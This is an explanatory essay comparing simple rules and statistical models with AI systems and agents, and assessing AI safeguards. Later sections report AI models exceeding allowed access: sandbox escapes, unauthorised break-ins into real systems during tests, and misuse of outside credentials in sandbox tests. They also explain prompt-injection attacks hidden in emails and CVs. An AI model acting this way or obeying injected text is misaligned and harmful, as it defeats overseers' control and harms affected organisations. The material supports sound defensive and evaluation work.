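| Level | How it would handle invoices | Hazard it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist or fixed rule | Software pays when a web form matches an order and a known bank account | A mistake in the rule affects every invoice, and unusual cases don't fit |
| Small readable model | A points score, fitted to past invoices, picks the ones a clerk should check | Errors and prejudices in the past data |
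| Narrow trained model | A model with hundreds of inputs estimates the chance of fraud | Patterns that nobody can see and that may stop holding |
| Fixed workflow with one language-model step | A language model copies the details of each emailed invoice into the form, and ordinary software does the rest | Invented details, and instructions hidden in the email |
| Autonomous agent | The model reads the mailbox, chooses its own steps and makes payments | Actions that nobody planned |

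An AI system usually has the hazards of the simpler alternative and adds its own. A fraud model with hundreds of inputs and a points score with five can both reproduce the same prejudices from past cases. But a clerk who reads the points score can notice that suppliers from one country get extra points and ask why, which is harder to do with the fraud model.

The language-model step exposes the process to text written by strangers. Suppose a criminal emails an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a new account. In the fixed workflow, the model can at worst copy the wrong account number into the form, and the software rejects it because that account isn't on file. An agent with access to the supplier records could change the account on file, so that the invoice passes the check, and then pay it. Moving from the workflow to an agent probably adds the most hazard, because the agent can act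 on its mistakes, and one action can disable the check that would have stopped the next.

Switching to a simpler alternative can also bring hazards back. A supplier who has to retype an invoice into a web form may enter the wrong amount, a mistake that a language model reading the original might not make.

### Predicting crime with two inputs

The best-known evidence for simple models comes from American courts. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and judges use it in decisions about bail and parole. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared it with untrained people and with a simple formula. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants, with details such as age, sex, current charge and earlier offences. The participants guessed whether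 each defendant would reoffend within two years and were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that a linear model with seven inputs predicted reoffending with 66.6% accuracy. When Dressel and Farid cut the inputs to two, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions, the model still did about as well as COMPAS, which uses 137 inputs.

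Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made COMPAS a central example in a case against "black boxes", meaning models that are too complicated to understand or that their owners keep secret. Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules:

- predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20
- predict one for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
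- predict one for anybody with more than three earlier offences

The list predicts no arrest for everybody else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules. It searches for the list that minimises the share of misclassified cases plus a penalty of λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

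Rudin argues that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and readability when the data consist of meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team more than the choice of algorithm, because it revealed faults in the data. Fewer inputs also mean fewer typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 1 − 0.99^130 = 73% chance of at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a form with three.

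However, COMPAS is a weak baseline. Rudin says that experts designed it from surveys, without any standard machine-learning method, so matching it is little evidence of how well the best learned model could do. But Rudin cites other studies in which readable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine-learning models. Even so, a developer can't charge much for three public rules, and Rudin doubts that courts will switch without a legal mandate.

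A tool that is right 65% of the time is wrong for roughly one defendant in three, and so is a three-rule list with the same error rates. Replacing the tool with the list removes the secrecy and most of the typing errors, but a wrong prediction can still affect somebody's freedom. The main advantage of the list is that a defence lawyer can see that it treats a 19-year-old man with no record as a likely reoffender, and can object.

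Going back to unaided human judgement could be worse. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and got similar results, with accuracy of 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own simple statistical model. Participants had been helped by learning after each guess whether they were right, feedback that judges rarely get. Without it, on a set of cases in which 11% of defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, people were right only 60% of the time, compared with 89% for both COMPAS and the simple model.

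Predicting that nobody would be rearrested also gives 89%, so that figure is less impressive than it sounds. A better test is whether a method ranks the people who reoffend near the top of a list. When Lin and colleagues gave everyone fuller information about another group of offenders, the half that people considered riskiest contained 58% of those who went back to prison, compared with 74% for the half chosen by an existing scored checklist and 80% for the half chosen by the simple statistical model. The participants were members of the public, so experienced judges might do better. Still, the results support using a small statistical model rather than the commercial program or unaided judgement.

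### Predicting the course of a life

COMPAS and its rivals work from fairly little information. A complicated model might gain more from thousands of inputs, which no person could weigh up. The Fragile Families Challenge tested this in 2017 with data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They gave teams the outcomes for half of the families to train their models on and held back the rest for scoring.

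Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, scored the 160 teams that sent in valid entries. They used R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from giving every family the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and guessing the average gives an R² of 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average, since √0.8 is about 0.89. The best entries were only slightly better than a benchmark the organisers built from four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the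 outcome.

Six outcomes may not be representative. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, from breakfast habits to household income, and trained up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate procedure typically predicted little better than a very simple one. The researchers used well-established methods, so newer models might do better. So far they have analysed only half of the families and are keeping the other half for a final check.

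The data may lack what decides these outcomes. A parent's new job or a serious accident when the child is 12 can't appear in records that stop at age nine. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from a long-running study to look for such causes. They think the sources of unpredictability they found may apply broadly. If so, an agency considering a complicated model for such a task should also doubt the simple model, and ask whether it needs to predict individual lives at all.

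### Newer models on tables of data

Since about 2022, developers have built large neural networks for spreadsheets, called tabular foundation models. They train each model on millions of artificial tables. A user can then give it a table of past patients, for example, and it estimates a new patient's risk without further training.

Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, compared three of the latest tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a form of logistic regression suited to rare events. The comparison tested calibration, which means, for example, that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should have the event. Nobody knows a real patient's true risk, so Ebrahim simulated patients whose risks were known exactly.

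In 48 main scenarios, TabPFN-3.5 matched logistic regression in 44 and beat it in four. Mitra-v2 matched it in 44 and beat it in two, with two unclear. TabICLv2 matched it in 40, beat it in four and lost in four. All the wins came in scenarios with only 200 past patients and an event that happened to 3% of them. But a model had to be better by a wide margin to count as a win, and in 12 of the scenarios even a perfect model would have counted only as a match. Ebrahim also generated 1,000 scenarios at random, and the new models were clearly better in 25–38% of these and clearly worse in none. A hospital that stays with logistic regression would therefore usually lose little, but it would lose something more often than the paper's title implies.

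The complicated models have a clearer lead on measures other than calibration. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a broad benchmark, TabArena, on which an older version, TabPFN-2.5, substantially outperformed carefully tuned decision-tree models, which had long been the standard choice for tables.

In medicine, replacing a neural network with boosted decision trees seems to reduce performance less than replacing boosted decision trees with logistic regression. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) reviewed clinical prediction studies and found typical scores of 0.78–0.80 for logistic regression, 0.83–0.87 for boosted decision trees and 0.84–0.88 for neural networks. The studies covered different diseases and used different measures, so these comparisons are rough.

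General chatbots are less useful on structured data. *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026) tested whether GPT and Gemini could identify heart disease from written descriptions of patients. A conventional model, a random forest, did best. Logistic regression, which runs on any laptop, scored 84.1%.

Some researchers are trying to make the complicated models readable. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network with interpretable parts. The network beat older readable models on nearly every dataset tested, and matched or fell slightly below XGBoost, a strong tree-based method. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last step of a tabular foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of past cases. Across 55 datasets it performed about as well as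 existing models. A doctor could look up which past patients counted most towards a prediction, which is more than an after-the-fact explanation provides. The model is still harder to understand than three written rules, because the weights come from a large network that nobody can read.

### Better prediction or more places

Extra accuracy is worth paying for only if it helps somebody. A school district that uses predictions to decide which pupils get a tutor could do more good by choosing pupils better or by hiring more tutors. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares these options with the prediction-access ratio, which is the extra benefit from serving slightly more people divided by the extra benefit from slightly better prediction. Ignoring costs, a ratio above 1 favours serving more people.

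In Perdomo's simplest model, the benefit of the service varies between people along a bell curve. The total benefit, averaged over the whole population, is

V = αμ + γσφ(z)

where α is the share of people served, μ is the average benefit and σ is the standard deviation of the benefit. The quality of the predictor is γ, the square root of its R². The last factor, φ(z), is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off z that leaves a share α of people above it. The district would achieve αμ by choosing pupils at random, and prediction adds the rest.

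An invented district has 10,000 pupils and 200 tutoring places, so α is 0.02 and φ(z) is 0.0484. Tutoring raises a pupil's test score by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The predictor explains 4% of the variation, so γ is 0.2. The benefit per pupil is 0.02 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 × 0.0484 = 0.0884, or 884 points across the district.

| | Pupils tutored | Variation explained | Total gain in points |
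|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 200 | 4% | 884 |
| 100 more places | 300 | 4% | 1,280 |
| Slightly better predictor (γ = 0.21) | 200 | 4.4% | 908 |
| Much better predictor (γ = 0.36) | 200 | 13% | 1,280 |

One percentage point more access adds 396 points, about 16 times the 24 points added by an increase of 0.01 in γ. If 100 places cost €100,000, improving the predictor by that amount is better value only if it costs less than about €6,000. To match 100 new places through prediction alone, the district would have to more than triple the share of variation it can explain. Given the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, that may be impossible no matter how much the district spends.

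This is because a better predictor only improves the choice of which 200 pupils get a tutor, whereas each new place gives one more pupil a tutor. When places are scarce and benefits vary a lot around a small average, the ratio is roughly γ/α, so it rises as the service gets smaller. Perdomo's formal result covers services that reach less than 5% of the population.

The argument also assumes that the service helps most people who get it, so it doesn't apply to Amsterdam's welfare investigations or to decisions about jail, where "more access" would mean investigating or jailing more people. And the predictor has to forecast who will benefit from tutoring, which is harder than forecasting who will get bad grades.

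Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, measure what share of the people in most need a programme finds, which does not require forecasting benefits. Using records of 274,515 German jobseekers, they tested a complicated model that predicted how long each would stay unemployed, with an R² of 0.15. About 15% of the unemployment spells lasted more than a year. An employment office that used the model to pick 10% of jobseekers for extra attention would find 28% of the long-term unemployed, and one that picked 25% would find 56%. To find three quarters of them, an office would have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers.

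They conclude that prediction is a "first and last-mile effort". Going from no information to a rough model helps a great deal, and so does perfecting a system that is already nearly perfect. Most public programmes are in between, where expanding screening capacity by one percentage point usually reaches more people than raising R² by one point.

They also replaced the complicated model with a decision tree four questions deep that fits on one sheet of paper. The tree found 1–8% fewer of the people in need. An office can make up that loss by screening a few more people, and caseworkers can follow the tree without new software.

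These comparisons aren't enough to set a budget, because a point of capacity and a point of R² can cost very different amounts. A country can build a better model once and use it in every office, while extra screening requires paying staff every year. For a large national service, that cost difference could outweigh even a ratio well above 1. But a small agency has probably spent its money badly if most of its budget goes to a sophisticated predictor and it can then help only 2% of its clients.

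### Where the AI option wins

In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, software scored the images and marked suspicious areas, and most low-risk images went to a single radiologist. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without. False alarms did not increase, and earlier results from the trial showed that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

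The benefit to patients is less certain than the higher detection rate. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Screening can also find slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone, and these raise the detection rate too. Even so, a hospital that kept AI out of screening on principle would miss more cancers and use more of its radiologists' time.

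Simple models cannot compete with deep learning on images. A defendant's age and number of convictions are already meaningful on their own, but a mammogram is millions of pixels, and nobody can write a three-rule list for those. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy for images. Free text may be similar. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used language models on essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment. The study covers only one generation in one country, but it suggests that a capable model helps most when it can use information that a simple one cannot.

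The mammography software is still a narrow model. It scores one kind of image, can't contact anyone or change a record, and leaves the decision to a radiologist. The trial is strong evidence for using AI in breast screening, but it provides no evidence for using a general-purpose agent there. Similarly, driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers, but they can only drive, so their safety record isn't evidence for using a general-purpose agent either.

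### Workflows, agents and Scientist AI

Anthropic and OpenAI both advise customers against building agents when something simpler would work. Anthropic's *Building Effective Agents* (2024) recommends finding the simplest solution that works and adding complexity only when necessary, which may mean building no agent at all. It distinguishes workflows, in which ordinary code fixes the order of the steps, from agents, in which the model's output determines the next step. OpenAI's *A Practical Guide to Building Agents* (2025) says that a conventional program may be enough when a task doesn't need an agent's judgement. This advice is more credible than it would be from a critic, because both companies earn money when customers use more AI.

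Their reasons are mainly cost, speed and reliability. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time (0.99^20). A workflow with one such step succeeds 99% of the time. Agents can notice and correct some of their own errors, and they have improved quickly, so the reliability argument is getting weaker. The safety argument is not getting weaker, because a more capable agent can also do more damage with the same access.

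In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a much larger substitution for the most advanced AI. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own and take no actions. People could use it to speed up research, check whether an agent's planned action is dangerous, and help design more capable AI safely.

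A system that only answers questions could still influence the world through its answers. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its forecasts come true. If it predicts a run on a bank, customers who read the forecast may rush to withdraw their money and cause the run. A model trained this way could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues would therefore design the training objective so that it doesn't depend on what happens in the world after the model answers. They would also restrict the model to hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

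The obvious objection is that people want agents. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only advise will lose out to systems that act, because waiting for a person to carry out each recommendation is slow and expensive. The company with the invoices wants them paid, and advice on which to pay leaves most of that work undone. An adviser is also easy to turn into an agent, since a short program can query the Scientist AI for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, feed back the result and repeat.

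This objection is strong for office work but weaker for research. A chemist who asks why a reaction fails wants an explanation, so Scientist AI is a plausible substitute there and in other work where the user needs only an answer. Elsewhere, somebody would have to stop customers from connecting it to a program that acts. In its proposed use as a check on other agents, Scientist AI is a safeguard rather than a substitute, because the agents stay in place.

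### Replacements that repeat the problem

For decades, manufacturers used bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical that can imitate the hormone oestrogen, in hard plastic bottles and the linings of food cans. When customers began to avoid it, many manufacturers switched to the closely related chemicals bisphenol S and bisphenol F, and labelled their products "BPA-free". Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, reviewed laboratory studies of the replacements and found that they affected hormones about as much as BPA did. Parents could therefore learn little about a bottle's safety from the label, even though it was accurate.

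Safety specialists call this regrettable substitution. It often happens because researchers have studied the old substance for years and the new one hardly at all, so the new one has no known dangers. The replacement can also move the danger to somebody else. N-vinyl formamide is safer to handle than the nerve poison acrylamide, but factories need highly toxic hydrogen cyanide to make it.

The closest AI parallel to replacing BPA with bisphenol S, which keeps much of BPA's chemistry, is removing a sensitive input from a model. Amsterdam left nationality out of its welfare model, but the first version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. Other inputs can carry much of the same information. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are both correlated with race in American crime data, so a model that never uses race can still treat racial groups differently.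 A statement that a model doesn't use nationality, like a "BPA-free" label, therefore doesn't show that the original problem is gone.

A newer model can also be a regrettable replacement for an older one whose faults are well known. In Ebrahim's simulations with 3,000 past patients, TabICLv2 predicted an average risk of about 2.35% for an event that happened to 3% of people. Among 100,000 patients, it would predict about 650 too few events, while logistic regression was close to correct. Much of the error probably comes from a setting that the developers chose and few hospitals would think to check. In related tests, changing it removed up to about half of the model's calibration error.

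Choosing a language model over a simpler tool can also weaken privacy. *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* prefers language models to the more accurate random forest on privacy grounds, since the hospital can describe a patient in words without sharing exact test results. But a description of somebody's heart symptoms is still medical information, and the experiment sent it over the internet to GPT and Gemini, which outside companies run. A random forest can run on the hospital's own computer without sending data to anyone.

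Before switching, a buyer can catch some of these problems by testing the replacement on its own cases for the fault that ruled out the original. The test needs enough data. Ebrahim found that when a model was used in a population where the event was more or less common, adjusting it with records from 500 local patients largely corrected its predictions. In simulations of models built on 500 patients, adjusting them with only 100 local records made the predictions worse.

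## What safeguards in a capable system can and cannot do

Some jobs need a capable system. A software company that wants bugs fixed overnight needs an agent that can read, change and run code, and a points score or web form can't do that work. If the company uses such an agent, it has to rely on safeguards.

### The case for deploying with safeguards

The main attraction of safeguards is that the company keeps the benefits of a capable system. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that in mid-2025 it would have refused outright to give its model Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. By May 2026 it routinely granted that access, and its developers got more done. Anthropic sells Claude, so its claim about productivity is weaker evidence than a measurement would be, but it is taking this risk with its own services.

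Use also reveals faults that testing misses, because customers try things that testers didn't think of. In July 2026 Anthropic brought back its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a new filter, after the discovery of a jailbreak (a way to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) had prompted US export controls. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the filter blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". This is a real repair, but up to one attempt in a hundred may still succeed.

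Safeguards can also become less intrusive. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its protection just as robust. When the filter blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older and less capable Claude model answers instead. This is substitution for a single request, and the user loses much less than if the whole system were replaced.

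Learning from use depends on somebody noticing the fault, and a filter that has failed can flag nothing, just like one that has nothing to catch. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that one of its classifiers, the models that sort requests into safe and dangerous, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months.

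The first failure also has to be small enough to learn from. A shop can refund a customer whom its assistant overcharged, but a clinic cannot take back medical records once they are public. Anthropic divides the risk from its agents into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It reports that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance, while the possible damage grows with the agents' abilities. Suppose an agent's chance of a serious failure in a year falls from 1% to 0.1%, but a company gives it enough access to lose €1 million instead of €10,000. The expected loss still rises from €100 to €1,000 a year.

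### Fixed limits and learned measures

Safeguards for AI divide into fixed limits and learned measures, much as Hendershot's guards divide into passive and active. A fixed limit does not depend on any model's judgement. For example, an agent without a password for the payroll system cannot change salaries there, and an agent on a computer with no network connection cannot send data out. Learned measures, which include refusal training, filters and most automatic monitoring, rely on a trained model to recognise danger, and they work only some of the time. Testers can only try them on a sample of attacks and count the misses, and the result applies to attacks that resemble the sample.

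A fixed limit holds whatever the model does, but only if it is actually in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. A configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. As a result, attacks meant for a simulation reached real systems.

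A limit made of software can also have flaws. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test after escaping an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can find them in the software that contains it. The safest way to limit such a model is to leave out the components it would need. If the computer has no network hardware, for example, the model can't use a software flaw to connect it to a network.

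Anthropic found no case in which a model broke through its own sandbox software during evaluations. (A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, tools and networks a program can reach.) It did find configuration mistakes that models had exploited, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and now asks unreleased models to try to escape, so it can fix the weaknesses they find.

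The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access while testing how well Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute took the simplest remedy and no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests.

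Anthropic thinks that behaviour like that in its own four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems plausible, but it is a prediction about how a model will behave, and a test without internet access doesn't depend on that prediction being right.

Fixed limits have a different weakness: they are crude. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that a valid password or key may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take there. Suppose a customer service agent is allowed to issue refunds of up to €50. The cap prevents a refund of €5,000, but the agent can still send €50 to the wrong person, and a thousand such mistakes cost €50,000. Within the limits, the company depends on the model's judgement, on filters and on its staff.

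For some hazards, developers can set hardly any fixed limits. If a chatbot can explain how to make a dangerous substance, the harm is in the text it produces, so disconnecting it from every other system does not remove the hazard. The developer can remove the knowledge from the training data or not offer the chatbot. Otherwise, it can only use learned safeguards and control who may use the chatbot.

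### The arithmetic of layers

Developers seldom rely on one learned measure. A typical product combines a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, a filter on what goes in or out, and a monitor that reviews what the model does. Suppose each of these three layers misses 10% of harmful attempts. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

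Out of 10,000 attempts, ten succeed.

Now suppose that all three layers miss the same 500 of the 10,000 attempts, and that each layer also misses 500 of the remaining 9,500 at random. The 500 attempts that all three layers miss succeed. The chance that all three miss any one of the remaining attempts is (500/9,500)³, or about 0.015%, which adds one or two successes. The total is about 501, or 5% of all attempts. That is fifty times as many as before, even though each layer still misses 1,000 attempts when tested alone.

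The general formula, for n layers that each miss a share m of attempts, with a fraction s of those misses common to all layers, is

P = sm + (1 − sm) × ((m − sm) / (1 − sm))ⁿ

Extra layers quickly shrink the second part of the formula and do nothing to the first.

| Share of misses common to all layers | One layer | Three layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| One in ten | 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
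| Half | 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even a small overlap in what the layers miss limits the benefit of adding more. If one miss in ten is common to all the layers, doubling their number from three to six barely helps.

Layers are likely to miss the same requests when developers build them from similar models and train them on similar examples, because a request in an unfamiliar form may be unfamiliar to all of them. A single mistake can also affect several tests or layers. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

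Anthropic had the same difficulty with monitoring when it searched for these incidents. It first used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of records that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for simple signs of a connection, such as public internet addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Combining a simple scan with a model's judgement was sensible, since the two probably miss different things. But the model reviewing the flagged records was also Claude, and it may have the same blind spots as the Claude models it was judging.

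An extra layer is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the existing ones. A fixed limit usually does, because it doesn't interpret text. If 5% of attacks get past three filters, a fourth filter of the same type may stop none of them, whereas a cap on payments limits the loss from each one. A buyer should also ask the supplier what share of test attacks got past all the layers together, because multiplying the layers' separate miss rates gives that share only if their failures are independent.

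### Why prompt injection may never go away

Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, is a good test of learned measures because software engineers have already solved a similar problem, called SQL injection. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. An attacker types a command into a box meant for something harmless, such as a name, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending the website's own command separately from what the user types, so that the database never treats that text as a command.

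A language model has no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far. A recruiter might ask a model to score a candidate's CV against the job requirements. If the CV contains a hidden sentence telling the model to approve it, the model receives that sentence in the same form as the recruiter's request.

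Developers try to detect injected instructions, train models to give priority to the developer's instructions, and mark which parts of the text are data. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, recommends some of these methods because they make attacks harder. But they add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't make, so there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection was. The advice is to be wary of any product whose seller promises to "stop" it.

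David C compares the model to a deputy who has more authority than the people writing to it and might be confused by any of them. A designer should assume that an attacker can use all the model's tools, and ask what the worst result would be. The main protection should come from ordinary software that restricts those tools. One simple rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. A company would not let a stranger who emails it change its supplier records, so a model reading that stranger's email should not be able to change them either.

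Monitoring helps too. Attackers usually need several tries, and a log of failed actions can reveal an attack before it succeeds.

If these steps are not enough, David C concludes that the task "may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models). David C is a government specialist writing for people who build these systems, and most of the advice is about building them more safely. Leaving the model out is the last resort in the NCSC article but the first option in the hierarchy of controls.

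How much risk is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure. A recruiter who interviews someone because of a dishonest CV loses an hour, but a hospital cannot undo the harm if a message makes its AI assistant send out patient records. The same model with the same flaw could therefore be acceptable for screening CVs and unsuitable as the hospital's assistant.

SQL injection also looked hopeless once. It was at its worst around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, and is now rare on websites. Researchers may find an equally good remedy for language models, perhaps by changing how the models work. But websites became safe only after years of break-ins, and David C fears that companies will repeat this history by adding language models to most of their software before they have a remedy. A company can wait for the remedy before it gives a model access to its most sensitive systems.

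### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same reasoning into a design rule. It concerns three abilities that an agent might have:

- reading text from untrusted sources
- using private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

Meta advises developers to give an agent at most two of these three in a session, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, normally by a person who approves its actions.

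Meta's example is an assistant called Email-Bot, which reads a user's inbox and sends replies. As in OWASP's example, a malicious message could make the assistant forward private emails. That attack needs all three abilities, so removing any one of them prevents it.

| Ability removed | How Email-Bot changes | What the user gives up | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted text | It processes only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends | Summaries of all other mail | Trusted senders whose accounts are secure |
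| Using private data | It runs in a test environment with no sensitive data | Most of its value as an email assistant | Complete separation from the real inbox |
| Communicating freely | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Automatic replies to strangers | The recipient list, or the person's attention |

This is elimination inside a system, like OWASP's example of a plug-in that can only read mail. The email-and-payments assistant has all three abilities, so under Meta's rule it should not pay invoices unsupervised.

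However, only some versions of the rule count as elimination. A mail server that accepts only listed recipients removes the bot's ability to write to an attacker. That ability remains if a person approves each draft instead, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

Meta's rule also covers more than Willison's lethal trifecta, which concerns stolen data. Meta's third ability includes changing anything, so the rule also applies to an agent that sends no data out but can delete files or move money.

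An agent can have all three abilities at different times. Meta suggests that an agent could first search the internet with no access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems. The switch must go only one way. This leaves the agent more useful than a permanent ban on one ability would, but it is harder to check because the developer has to show that the restriction takes effect at the right moment every time.

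The rule has limits, most of which Meta lists. It does not protect against the agent's own mistakes or invented facts. An agent that can read mail from strangers and private files but cannot send anything can still give its user a false summary, and the user may act on it. The rule is also awkward for programs that run in the background, because nobody is available to approve their actions. Meta hopes that other AI agents will eventually approve them instead. That would replace a person's check with a learned measure, and the overseeing agent might miss the same hidden instructions as the agent it supervises. A company with such a program would be safer removing one of the three abilities.

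### How models behave in a weak sandbox

Learned measures can improve a great deal. The best current evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of whether its models stay inside a sandbox that they could leave. Pogorelec reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials in 39% of scenarios. The figure was 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

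O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe a larger Anthropic test called Siren. Each model gets a routine task inside a flawed sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish, such as a file, a password or an imitation of an internet service. Siren has 26 types of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The instructions may stress urgency or ask the model to search for something, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or permit it to use what is outside. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

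Siren distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox from using what is there without reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5 used what was there without such authorisation in 25.8% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7%. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the rate was between 0.6% and 1.6%. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, gives the same range for the newest models. These rates measure something different from the 3.1% and 39%, so the two sets of figures should not be combined. The newest models had become much less likely to misuse what they found, but they still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios.

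Plain instructions cut the models' attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68–96%. Anthropic described the sandbox and its rules to the models and told them to stop and report if they lacked a permission. It then added a tool for reporting security flaws and an automatic check on each action before it runs. With all three measures in place, five models never misused outside resources, and Mythos 5 did so in 0.1% of scenarios. That is an impressive result for a few paragraphs of instructions and some extra software, and it supports the case for deploying with safeguards.

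A system that never fails in a test can still fail in use. If a company runs 1,700 independent trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate could be nearly 0.2% (3/1,700, by a rule of thumb for 95% confidence). Siren's scenarios share 26 types of sandbox, so they are not fully independent and the true rate could be higher. But Anthropic designed them to be tempting, so failures in everyday work may be much rarer. Anthropic also warns against reading the results as probabilities of failure in real use.

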